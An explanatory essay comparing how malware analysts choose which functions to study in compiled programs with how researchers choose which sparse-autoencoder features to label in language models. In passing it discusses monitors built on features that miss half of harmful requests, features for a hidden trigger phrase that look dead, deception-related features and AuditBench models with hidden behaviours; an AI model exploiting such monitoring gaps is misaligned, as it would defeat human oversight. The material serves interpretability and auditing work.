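# Choosing what to label in compiled programs and in neural networks with millions of features

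## Programs, networks and the choice of what to label

Software reverse engineering means finding out what a compiled program does without its source code. Analysts do it to examine malware, look for security flaws and keep old systems running when the source code is lost. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers in that field compared it to reverse engineering early on. A 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), likens the task to a programmer's attempt to turn complicated binaries back into readable source code.

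Compiled programs and neural networks both contain more material than one person can read. An analyst who opens an unknown Windows program in a reverse-engineering tool sees several hundred or several thousand functions, most without a meaningful name. A researcher who wants to understand a language model can open a dictionary of its features, for instance on the public website Neuronpedia, which has numbered entries, a search box and a button that shows a random feature. If each has time to study only 40 functions or features carefully, they have to choose them before knowing what most of the functions or features do.

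### Functions and their names

A *binary* is a compiled program, studied without its source code. The compiler translates the source code into machine instructions and discards much of what made it readable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers on AI-assisted reverse engineering, lists names, types, abstractions and the designer's intent among the things that can be lost. The division into functions largely survives. A *function* is a unit of code that other parts of the program can call, such as a routine that opens a file or computes a checksum. Analysts usually read a binary one function at a time.

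Analysts read compiled programs with two kinds of tool. A disassembler turns the raw bytes into assembly language, one line per machine instruction, and estimates where each function begins and ends. A decompiler reconstructs something like source code, though with made-up variable names. Ghidra is a free tool that does both, and *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) used it to decompile 1,000 Windows programs. Ghidra gives a nameless function a placeholder built from its address, such as FUN_00401000. To *label* the function is to replace the placeholder with a short description of what the code does. An analyst who works out that FUN_00401000 decrypts the program's settings might rename it decrypt_settings. The new name then appears wherever the program calls that function, so one label also makes the functions that call it easier to read.

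Some readable text stays in the file. An *import* is a function that the program calls from the operating system or an outside library. The file usually lists it by name because Windows needs the name to connect the program to the function when the program starts. A *string* is a piece of stored text, such as an error message or a web address. Software can list imports and strings in seconds, before anyone has read the code. The program may also contain *library code*, ready-made routines that other people wrote for jobs such as compressing data or formatting dates. Sava and colleagues note that many of the functions a decompiler recovers contain library code or boilerplate, and an analyst who recognises such a function has little reason to read it.

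### Features and how to find them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, 5,120 of them in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. You can picture this list as an arrow in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so the arrow would lean further in the "French" direction when the text is in French. They call such a direction a feature. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature more loosely, as a detector that activates for one specific concept.

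A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 directions at right angles to one another. A model can still hold more features than that, and more than it has neurons (its individual computing units), if the features' directions overlap. This arrangement is called *superposition*, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) set out the theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. Suppose French text pushes the number up and any mention of a dog pushes it down. As long as the two rarely occur together, the sign of the number shows which one is present. When they do occur together, they partly cancel and the reading is wrong, an error called interference. Superposition therefore depends on the features being rare. As they become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both with a share of error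 that approaches zero, while a purely linear readout still leaves at least half the variation in each unexplained.

If a model does pack its concepts in this way, looking at one neuron at a time will show mixtures. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that tries to undo the packing. It learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few active features out of a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder computes

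fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

x is the model's list of numbers for one token, and wᵢ is a list of the same length that the encoder has learned for feature i. The product wᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points the same way as wᵢ. The learned number bᵢ shifts this sum up or down, and ReLU turns any negative value into zero. The output, fᵢ(x), is the activity of feature i on that token, and zero means the feature is off. In the decoder, dᵢ is feature i's direction, Σᵢ adds up over all features, c is a fixed starting point, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

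Training adjusts all these numbers to keep down the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second penalizes each feature's activity in proportion to the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weighting by length stops the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by combining tiny activities with huge directions. The penalty favors solutions that use few features at a time. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Later designs enforce sparsity more directly. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero.

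The full set of features learned for one place in one model is called a *dictionary*. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer to call its entries "latents", because a direction an autoencoder learns may not match a concept the model uses. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both the direction and the concept. Below, it means the learned direction.

A feature is first identified by a number, as a compiled function is by its address, and labelling it carefully takes work. Templeton and colleagues found that feature 1,013,764 of their smallest dictionary was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python function. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on typing errors in English prose. Division by zero and invalid inputs activated it too, so "code error" described it better than "typo" did. They then used *steering*,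 which means raising or lowering a feature's activity to see how behaviour changes. When they forced this feature to a high value on a correct program, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist.

In late 2026, researchers began to dispute whether anyone needs a learned dictionary. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known unreadable neurons, which came from an early image model, and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied measurements from a language model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arguing the other side, inneratom-ai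 (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. As model size increased in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

This dispute matters less than it might seem for the choice of what to study. Switching from features to neurons removes the need to train a dictionary, but there are still many units to choose from. When Shone and Dunlap put neurons to practical use in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they still had to use an AI agent or a similarity search to select neurons by what made each one fire and what it added to the output.

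### How long the lists are

Sava and colleagues decompiled 1,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. The median program had 304 functions, but a few very large programs, the largest with 49,519, raised the mean to 1,208. Malicious programs tended to be smaller, with a median of 207 functions compared with 364 for harmless ones.

Anthropic's three dictionaries of 2024 had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, all for a single layer in the middle of the model. A feature is *alive* if it activates at least once on a large test sample of text, in this case 10 million tokens, and *dead* otherwise. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million alive features.

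Those figures are out of date, and recent public releases tend to spread smaller dictionaries over every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* covers Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features each. *Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, covers seven models. For Qwen3.5-27B, it provides 81,920 features at each of 64 layers, or 5.2 million in total. The Qwen Team reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all its dictionaries. The total overstates the variety of features, though. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from different layers, they repeatedly found features that represented more or less the same concept.

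The table shows what 40 items amount to in each case, and how long one person would need for the whole list, assuming ten minutes an item and 2,000 working hours a year.

| List | Items | Share that 40 items cover | Time to study all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Windows program (Sava and colleagues) | 304 functions | 13% | just over a week |
| Largest Windows program (Sava and colleagues) | 49,519 functions | 0.08% | about 4 years |
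| Qwen3.5-27B, all layers (*Qwen-Scope*) | 5.2 million features | 0.0008% | about 440 years |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest dictionary (Templeton and colleagues) | 12 million alive features | 0.0003% | about 1,000 years |

A determined analyst could read an entire ordinary program, but nobody could read all of either dictionary. A program's programmers and compiler largely determine how many functions it has, whereas a researcher sets the size of a dictionary before training starts. Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary are more specific versions of features in a smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The number of features is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to know about a model, though it is a fair measure of how much a researcher has to choose from.

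### What triage means

*Triage* means deciding, before close study, which items get attention first and which get none. It starts from a list of N items, a budget of k items that someone can study closely, and a question that makes some of the items relevant. A *selector* is a rule that ranks the functions or features, normally from information that costs little to collect. The analyst studies the top k and leaves the rest. *Recall* measures how well the selector did:

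recall = relevant items among the k chosen ÷ relevant items among all N

Picking k of N items at random gives an expected recall of k/N. For 40 picks in the median program, that is 13%, or about one of eight relevant functions. In a dictionary with 12 million alive features, of which 1,000 are relevant, a researcher would have to pick 40 at random about 300 times to expect one relevant feature. An analyst with a small program can therefore get by with a mediocre selector or none, while what a researcher sees of a large dictionary depends almost entirely on the selector.

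Researchers sample at random to estimate what the whole list is like. Templeton and colleagues drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random to find out which kind was easier to interpret on average. A triaged set cannot be used for this comparison, because the selector has deliberately picked unusual items. Triage also differs from searching for one known item. A researcher who wants the feature for the physicist Richard Feynman can feed the model his name and see which features become active. An analyst doing triage often has only a broad concern, such as data theft or deception, and does not know how many relevant items exist or what form they take.

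Security teams also use "triage" for sorting whole files. *TRIAGE-CPG* ultimately classifies the whole program as benign, suspicious or malicious, and choosing functions is an intermediate step. The classification can be right even if the system read none of the harmful code, so accuracy on files is at best indirect evidence of how well the selector chooses functions. *SoK* uses "triage" for the opening stage of an analysis, in which the analyst characterises a binary with light techniques and sets priorities for what follows. The definition above covers only the setting of priorities, and applies it to the parts inside one program or network. Automatic labelling, in which a language model writes a description for every function or feature, does not determine which ones deserve a person's time.

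The next questions are which selectors find a large share of the relevant functions or features within a practical budget, and what people can claim about a network that is only partly labelled. An analyst who finds the function that encrypts a victim's files and the one that displays the ransom note has shown that the program is ransomware, whatever the unread functions do. To show that a program is harmless, the analyst has to know something about the unread functions too. Many of the claims people would like to make about a network's safety likewise depend on the features left unlabelled. Even a labelled feature supports less than its name suggests. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying.

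## Why labelling everything by machine does not end the choice

Language models can now label features across a whole dictionary. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), for example, reports labels and scores for 16,299 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary for a model that reads chest X-rays. If a machine could label all 12 million alive features in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary, a researcher could search the labels for relevant features. Whether this makes triage unnecessary depends on how the machine produces the labels and how well they hold up when tested.

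### How a machine writes a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out the standard pipeline and released the code. They first run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. Next they show a second language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activate one feature, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer then writes a description of the feature. It described one that was active on "return", "circle back" and "retreat" as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Finally, another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new text.

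The label depends on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer that sees only the strongest examples writes concise descriptions that fit those examples but miss much of the weaker activity. Examples from the whole range can lead to descriptions that are too broad. A 2024 forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, had warned about labels based on only the strongest examples. According to the post, most of the text that activates the feature Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge has nothing to do with the bridge.

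Rare features are also hard to label because the explainer needs examples of them firing. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired in the 10-million-token sample. The figure fell to 1% when the team used text closer to the dictionary's training data. Someone looking for features that respond to unusual and dangerous requests would therefore need a sample that contains such requests.

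### How a machine scores a label

In *detection*, the scorer reads the description and a set of new passages, and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the feature. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, takes the share of correct answers as the score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula:

score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active in passage m and 0 if not, and ŷₘ is the scorer's guess. The bracket is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If half the passages activate the feature, random guessing scores about 0.5.

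*Fuzzing* works on single tokens. The scorer is given passages with some tokens marked and picks out the passages where the right tokens are marked. A description that identifies the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. *Simulation*, an older method, compares the scorer's predictions of the feature's strength on every token with the true values.

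The table gives their cost estimates for scoring on 100 passages per feature. Except for embedding, the prices are for Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open model. The last column shows how closely each score's ranking of 81 descriptions agreed with the ranking from human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | What the scorer does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
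| Simulation | Predicts strength on every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judges whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Compares description and passage by similarity of meaning | $50 | 0.32 |

All these methods test whether a description predicts what activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues also scored descriptions of a feature's effect on the model's output. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple pattern. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this second test on average, so a researcher who discards every low-scoring feature may lose some that are easy to understand by their effects.

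Inactive passages picked at random make detection too easy. Suppose a feature fires only on drug doses and its label is "medical text". Few random passages are medical, so the label separates active from inactive passages well even though it is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) adds inactive passages on which a similar feature fires. The researchers also write the labels from one set of articles and test them on another, and have two language models from different companies test each other's labels.

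### What it costs

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing descriptions at $200 per million features. At that price, labels for all 12 million alive features would cost $2,400. Scoring them by both detection and fuzzing would add about $150,000. Scoring also cost more than labelling in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), where labelling 540 features with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost about $5 and scoring them cost about $45.

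More recently, in April 2026, Chen, He and Mesgarani estimated in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* that a label by GPT-5.2 and a more demanding evaluation by GPT-5 mini cost $0.0235 per feature. That comes to about $12,300 for a dictionary of 524,288 features and about $280,000 for 12 million. They consider labelling every feature wasteful, so they select features first. Across 2,000 prompts for one narrow task, their selector kept about 4,400 different features, which cost $103 to label and score.

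The difference between $103 and $12,300 may decide whether a university group can do the work. A large AI company, however, could easily pay $280,000 and would get labels it could reuse for any question. The objection to triage is therefore largely right about cost, but it is weaker on the value of the labels.

### Unlabelled, machine-labelled and verified

An unlabelled feature has only a number. A machine-labelled feature has a description that a language model inferred from examples, perhaps with a score. A verified feature has a description that also passed a test it could have failed. Someone has checked the feature on new text that should activate it and similar text that should not. If the claim is about the model's behaviour, they have also changed the feature's activity by steering or ablation and measured the effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues did this for the "code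 error" feature, but for few of the millions of others.

Some researchers already distinguish these states. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check and treats the paper's own short labels as aids to the reader. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measures how regularly a feature fires and, separately, what happens when researchers switch it off.

Machine labels can fail badly when tested. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Text generated from that label did not activate the feature at all, because it responded to one programming language, Dart. Neuronpedia had labelled another feature as third-person singular verbs, but the feature fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper presents these cases to show off a better explainer, so they are little evidence of how common such failures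 are. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers used machine labels as the correct answers for a new explainer, then examined cases that had counted as its errors. Low-quality machine labels accounted for 43.5% of these cases, and actual mistakes by the new explainer for 27%. The share of all machine labels that are poor is probably lower than 43.5%.

A stronger model would not necessarily write better descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored little higher than Llama's, and that both were about as good as a human's. Those models are old, but the comparison suggests that the examples used to write the descriptions are part of the problem. A description based only on text that activates a feature does not establish what else would activate it.

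### Features that miss what their label covers

A label can accurately describe the passages that activate a feature and still mislead, because the feature may not activate on other text of the same kind. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's *sensitivity* as the share of such text that activates it. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten new ones like them, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. They didn't show the model the feature's label, so a bad label could not lower the measured sensitivity.

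They worked with a million-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were similar to the original examples, the team had people judge 62 that did not activate the feature. The judges rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

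About 6% of the features that looked well understood missed at least half of what they appeared to represent. The true share could be higher, because the test excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. This removed 79% of the features and probably favoured simple ones. A detection score does little to reveal the problem, because its active passages all come from text on which the feature fired. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" fires on only half of all harmful requests, every example on its page will support the label, but a monitor that relies on it will miss the other half.

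### Automating the experiments

Language models can run experiments too, so one could raise the objection again. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that tested a feature vaguely labelled "multithreading synchronization" and confirmed that it fired on locking commands in several programming languages. The agent also tried a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door, and the feature did not fire.

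Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, measured what this kind of testing costs. Their agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the description. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a tested label cost $0.0061, compared with $0.0002 for an untested one. With GPT-5.4, they estimate that a tested label would cost about $0.12. At these prices, testing 12 million features would cost between $73,000 and $1.5 million.

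One feature's original label was knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, which had a respectable detection score of 0.89. When the agent tested the label, the feature was no more active on texts that matched it than on the controls. The feature actually responded to informal French. The overall results are less convincing. A revised description ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, but up to four revisions competed with one original. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The agent also leaves steering out of its ranking unless the user asks for it, so it normally tests only what makes a feature fire.

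### Which features repay the expense

If scoring and testing cost far more than writing labels, it makes sense to spend the money on promising features. One promising sign is that a feature reappears when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that machine labels for such stable features get noticeably higher detection scores. Unstable features more often respond to punctuation or word fragments.

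Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used stability to select features. Boltz-1 predicts protein structure, and its features fire on amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. For each feature, a language model was given four stretches of protein on which the feature fired and one on which it did not, and had to pick the odd one out. A feature passed if the model succeeded at least half the time. Of 141 features, 17 passed. Testing only the 17 most stable features would have found nine of these, raising the success rate from 12% to 53% and cutting the language-model cost per find by a factor of 5.2. That saving does not account for the cost of training the extra dictionaries.

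A simpler filter, which ranked features by how consistently they fired on a single type of amino acid, did better, finding 12 of the 17 with the same number of tests. The language model had been judging mostly by amino-acid type, and a rule that compared only the types was right slightly more often than the model. The stability filter also threw out four of the five features linked to functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc, while the simpler filter kept four of them. A biologist would probably have wanted these features most. This was a small test on one layer of a protein model, and the researchers thought of the simpler filter after seeing the results. But it shows that a selector can save money by choosing features that score well on the test while discarding the ones someone is looking for.

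### How many false alarms

Suppose a company labels all 12 million features and wants a person to verify the ones that matter. Checking every feature would take the 1,000 working years (2 million hours) estimated earlier, so the company has to screen the labels first, for instance by having a language model read each one for signs of deception.

Suppose also that 100 features matter, and that the screen finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The number of flagged features is then

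0.9 × 100 + 0.001 × 11,999,900 ≈ 90 + 12,000 = 12,090

Only 90 of the 12,090 flagged features are relevant, or one in 134. The screen still helps greatly, because one person could check the flagged features in about a year, while checking every feature would take about a thousand years. But a researcher who has time to check only 40 flagged features, picked at random, would have about a 74% chance of finding none that are relevant. Another ten relevant features are among the millions that the screen did not flag.

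The false-alarm rate affects the workload far more than the share of relevant features found. Catching all 100 relevant features would add ten to the list, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 10,800. An actual search by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had a similar yield. Their deliberately permissive first search for features specific to five language families returned 8,353 candidates, of which 69 (0.8%) survived a check by a language model.

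A second automatic test could shorten the list further. If it kept 90% of the relevant features and 1% of the false alarms, 81 relevant features and about 120 others would remain, which one person could check in a week. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both depend on the same misleading label, or on the same unrepresentative examples, the second will repeat many of the first's errors. Testing on new text, as the agents do, is more useful here than having another model reread the label.

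### What reverse engineers gained from machine labels

Reverse engineers already work with machine-written names and comments. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts, each analysing two small programs of 26 functions. For one program, chosen at random, participants could ask a language model to summarise functions, rename them or look for vulnerabilities. The researchers graded each person's written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the grade by the time taken.

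With the language model, novices understood about 98% more per minute, which brought them level with the experts. The experts did not improve significantly. They were faster on standard algorithms but much slower on two functions with custom code. The language models named standard algorithms correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On all other functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

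With the language model, the average number of names, types and comments in the program also rose, from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Basque and colleagues conclude that those the model recovered were unhelpful more often than not. They did not count unhelpful items directly, but their main evidence is that the number the model wrote had no detectable correlation with understanding, whereas people who wrote more names and comments themselves understood the program better. Reading a summary was associated with better understanding when the participant then renamed the function themselves. The researchers suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis about the code.

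False alarms were rare, but three participants reported a buffer overflow, a common memory error, that did not exist. In each case the language model had suggested it, and they spent more than twice the average time on the functions involved. The participants used models such as GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. An analyst who doubts a machine-written name can read the function, and could check all 26 in an afternoon, at ten minutes each. Nobody can do that for 12 million features, so people who label by machine have to choose which labels to verify instead of which features to describe.

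## Setting aside what is already known

The safest items to skip are those that match something already understood, such as the standard routine for copying memory. This is *exclusion by recognition*. Skipping an item because it looks dull is riskier, because the analyst still doesn't know what it does. A short function without strings or imports looks dull, but it might decrypt the program's settings.

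Suppose an analyst excludes a share e of all N items, and a share m of the relevant items goes with them. Picking k of the remaining items at random then gives

expected recall = (k/N) × (1 − m)/(1 − e)

If an analyst labels k of N items at random without excluding any first, the expected recall (the share of relevant items labelled) is k/N. Excluding half the items first doubles recall if no relevant items are lost. Excluding items regardless of their relevance gains nothing, because the share of relevant items lost, m, then equals the share of all items excluded, e. However well the analyst chooses afterwards, recall cannot exceed 1 − m.

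An exclusion is safe if m is zero. The analyst cannot measure m without studying the excluded items, which would defeat the purpose. Recognizing those items can still give the analyst reason to believe that m is small, if each one is the same as an item somebody has already examined and what they learned rules it out for the question at hand.

### How FLIRT recognises a library function

IDA, a commercial disassembler made by Hex-Rays, recognises library functions with a method from 1996 called FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology). Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* explains why simply comparing bytes would fail. When a compiler translates a library function, the addresses of other functions in the finished program are not yet set. The compiler leaves blanks for them, and the linker, which joins the pieces into one program, fills them in. The same library function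 therefore has slightly different bytes in every program.

FLIRT masks the bytes that can vary. For each function in a library, it stores a pattern made of the first 32 bytes, with the variable ones blanked out. This is the first half of one pattern, in which each pair of characters stands for a byte and each pair of dots for a masked byte:

`558BEC0EFF7604..........59595DC3`

At every position in an unknown program, IDA checks whether a known function could start there. It keeps the byte patterns of known functions in a tree, where functions that begin with the same bytes share a branch, so the number of comparisons grows only logarithmically with the number of functions.

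Some functions have the same first 32 bytes, such as chmod, which changes a file's permissions, and access, which checks them, in one C library. For such functions, FLIRT compares a checksum called CRC16, a number computed from the bytes between position 33 and the next variable byte. If the checksums also match, it looks for a later position where the functions differ. The routines that convert text to upper and lower case are harder to tell apart, because their fixed bytes are identical and they differ only in which function they call. IDA has to recognise the called function first, then identify the caller on a second pass.

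A few functions remain impossible to tell apart. The C functions remove and unlink, for example, can have identical code. Hex-Rays calls this a collision, and the person who builds the signature file decides which names to keep. For triage, it hardly matters which of two library names a function gets, since the analyst can skip it either way. Mistaking the programmer's own code for library code would be much worse. Hex-Rays designed FLIRT to miss a function rather than misname one, and FLIRT leaves out functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something with a name.

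The core method has changed little. According to Hex-Rays' *Overview*, FLIRT 2.0, introduced in IDA 9.5, also records what each library function refers to. Once IDA has recognised a function, it can name the helper functions and data that the function uses, even if the helpers have no signatures of their own.

### What a library filter removes

Hex-Rays put the average share of library functions in real programs at 50%, though a tool may recognise fewer. capa, a free tool from the security company Mandiant, lists what a program can do by applying rules that expert reverse engineers wrote about system calls, constants and strings. In *capa 2.0*, Ballenthin, Raabe and colleagues (2021) describe adding FLIRT matching so that the tool would skip library code. It recognised 28% of the 186,000 functions in 206 samples as library code. The signatures covered only Microsoft's Visual Studio libraries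 and six open-source projects, so capa would have treated code from any other library as the programmer's own.

In the median program of 304 functions, removing 28% as library code raises the expected recall of 40 random picks from 13% to 18%. Removing half would raise it to 26%. Both figures assume that none of the removed functions are relevant. The gain is modest, but the step takes almost no time, because capa can match about 100,000 functions a second.

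The filter also made capa's other clues more reliable. The instruction cpuid reports a processor's model and capabilities. Malware can use it to detect a virtual machine, where analysts often run suspicious programs, so the developers wrote a rule that flagged it as a possible sign of evasion. They then found cpuid in about 15% of all executables. Ordinary memory-copying code uses it to check whether the processor supports newer, faster instructions.

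Dropping the rule would have meant missing real evasion, so capa now recognises the memory-copying routine that Visual Studio builds into programs and ignores cpuid there, while still flagging it in the programmer's own code. The instruction looks suspicious, and the developers could ignore it only because they knew what the routine was for.

capa does not discard everything about the functions it skips. Its rules can still use their names, so the AES encryption routine from the Crypto++ library counts as evidence that a program can encrypt data. An analyst rarely needs to read that routine, but may well want to read the function that calls it.

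### Flawed, altered and unrecognised libraries

An analyst who skips correctly matched library code can miss security flaws in it. OpenSSL 1.0.1f, for example, contains Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. FLIRT may correctly identify the function with the flaw, but knowing what a function is supposed to do does not rule out a bug. An analyst looking for security flaws therefore has reason to examine the matched function. Binarly, a security company, uses FLIRT signatures in its VulHunt tool to find the functions to check against its vulnerability rules.

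An attacker can also alter a library. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A contributor who had spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust hid malicious code in what looked like test files, and the build process inserted it into xz's compression library. On affected systems, the holder of a secret key could run commands through the remote-login service. Freund investigated partly because logins had become about half a second slower.

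Signatures made from an older, clean version of xz would not have matched the inserted functions, which would have stood out as unnamed code in a familiar library. Signatures made from version 5.6.1 would have labelled them as library code, and an analyst who recognised the library only by its name and version would have skipped them too. A match shows only that the code is the same as the copy used to make the signature, so that copy has to be trustworthy. The attacker also disguised the inserted code, which took control through a function called _get_cpuid, one underscore short of the name of the compiler's ordinary routine for querying the processor.

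*Issues with FLIRT aware malware* (McMaster, 2011) shows that a match can be false, because an attacker can write a function that IDA mistakes for a library function.

Missed matches are more common and less dangerous. JPCERT/CC's *How to Create F.L.I.R.T Signature Using Yara Rules for Static Analysis* reports that IDA's default signatures mostly fail on Linux malware, because a different library version, compiler or compiler setting changes the bytes. JPCERT/CC searched a malware database for similar programs that still had their function names, and built new signatures from those. In most of 50 samples built for Intel-type (x86) processors, the new signatures matched about 60% of the functions, though in five samples they matched only one function. In 50 samples built for ARM processors, they matched an average of 28%.

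The unmatched functions include the malware authors' own code, so these figures do not measure how much library code the signatures missed. For each library function missed, an analyst spends perhaps ten minutes on unnecessary reading. A false match causes no immediate problem, but it can hide the code the analyst is looking for.

### What could count as library code in a network

A programmer can add a finished library to a program, but nobody adds finished features to a neural network, because training adjusts all the weights together. The network's counterpart to library code has to be a group of features that researchers already understand well enough to skip.

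Dead features are the easiest to remove because they never fire in the sample, so leaving them out cannot affect a conclusion about that text. But nobody has identified what they respond to, and the sample is sometimes very small. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts a feature as dead during training if it has been off for more than 20 consecutive batches, or about 164,000 tokens. A feature that responded only to a secret trigger phrase would probably look dead in any ordinary sample.

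Features for punctuation, word fragments and single words seem better suited to exclusion by recognition, because a short label can describe them almost completely. Researchers already filter out low-level features in AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* offers some support for this filtering. Unstable features, which rarely reappear when researchers retrain a dictionary, are mostly of this kind. In a dictionary for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, switching off the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

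But the stable group also included features for single words, so a simple label does not show that a feature has little effect. A simple unit can also take part in a sensitive computation. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" to the output for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Someone studying what the model knows about hacking could miss that neuron if they filtered out single-word units.

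*Dense* features, which are active on a large share of text, resemble the runtime code that supports everything a program does. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, set the cut-off at 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that such features were a by-product of training, and some had tried to remove them with an extra penalty. The team took a dictionary for layer 25 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and removed every direction that its dense features covered from the model's activity. A new dictionary trained on what was left had almost no dense features. When the team instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again, so they reflect something in the model itself.

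Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A feature's activity cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to cover both ends of one scale. Some dense features track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. One pair closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair's direction lowered that uncertainty. About a fifth of the dense features at layer 25 (21 of them) mainly raised or lowered the chance of tokens that begin with a particular letter.

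Other dense features seem to follow whatever a passage is about. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Steering such features often moved the model's continuations towards the topic the feature had followed in that text, but the continuations could rarely be linked to its topics in other texts. A label based on one document could therefore be wrong for the next, and excluding the feature from a search for deception or any other topic might be a mistake.

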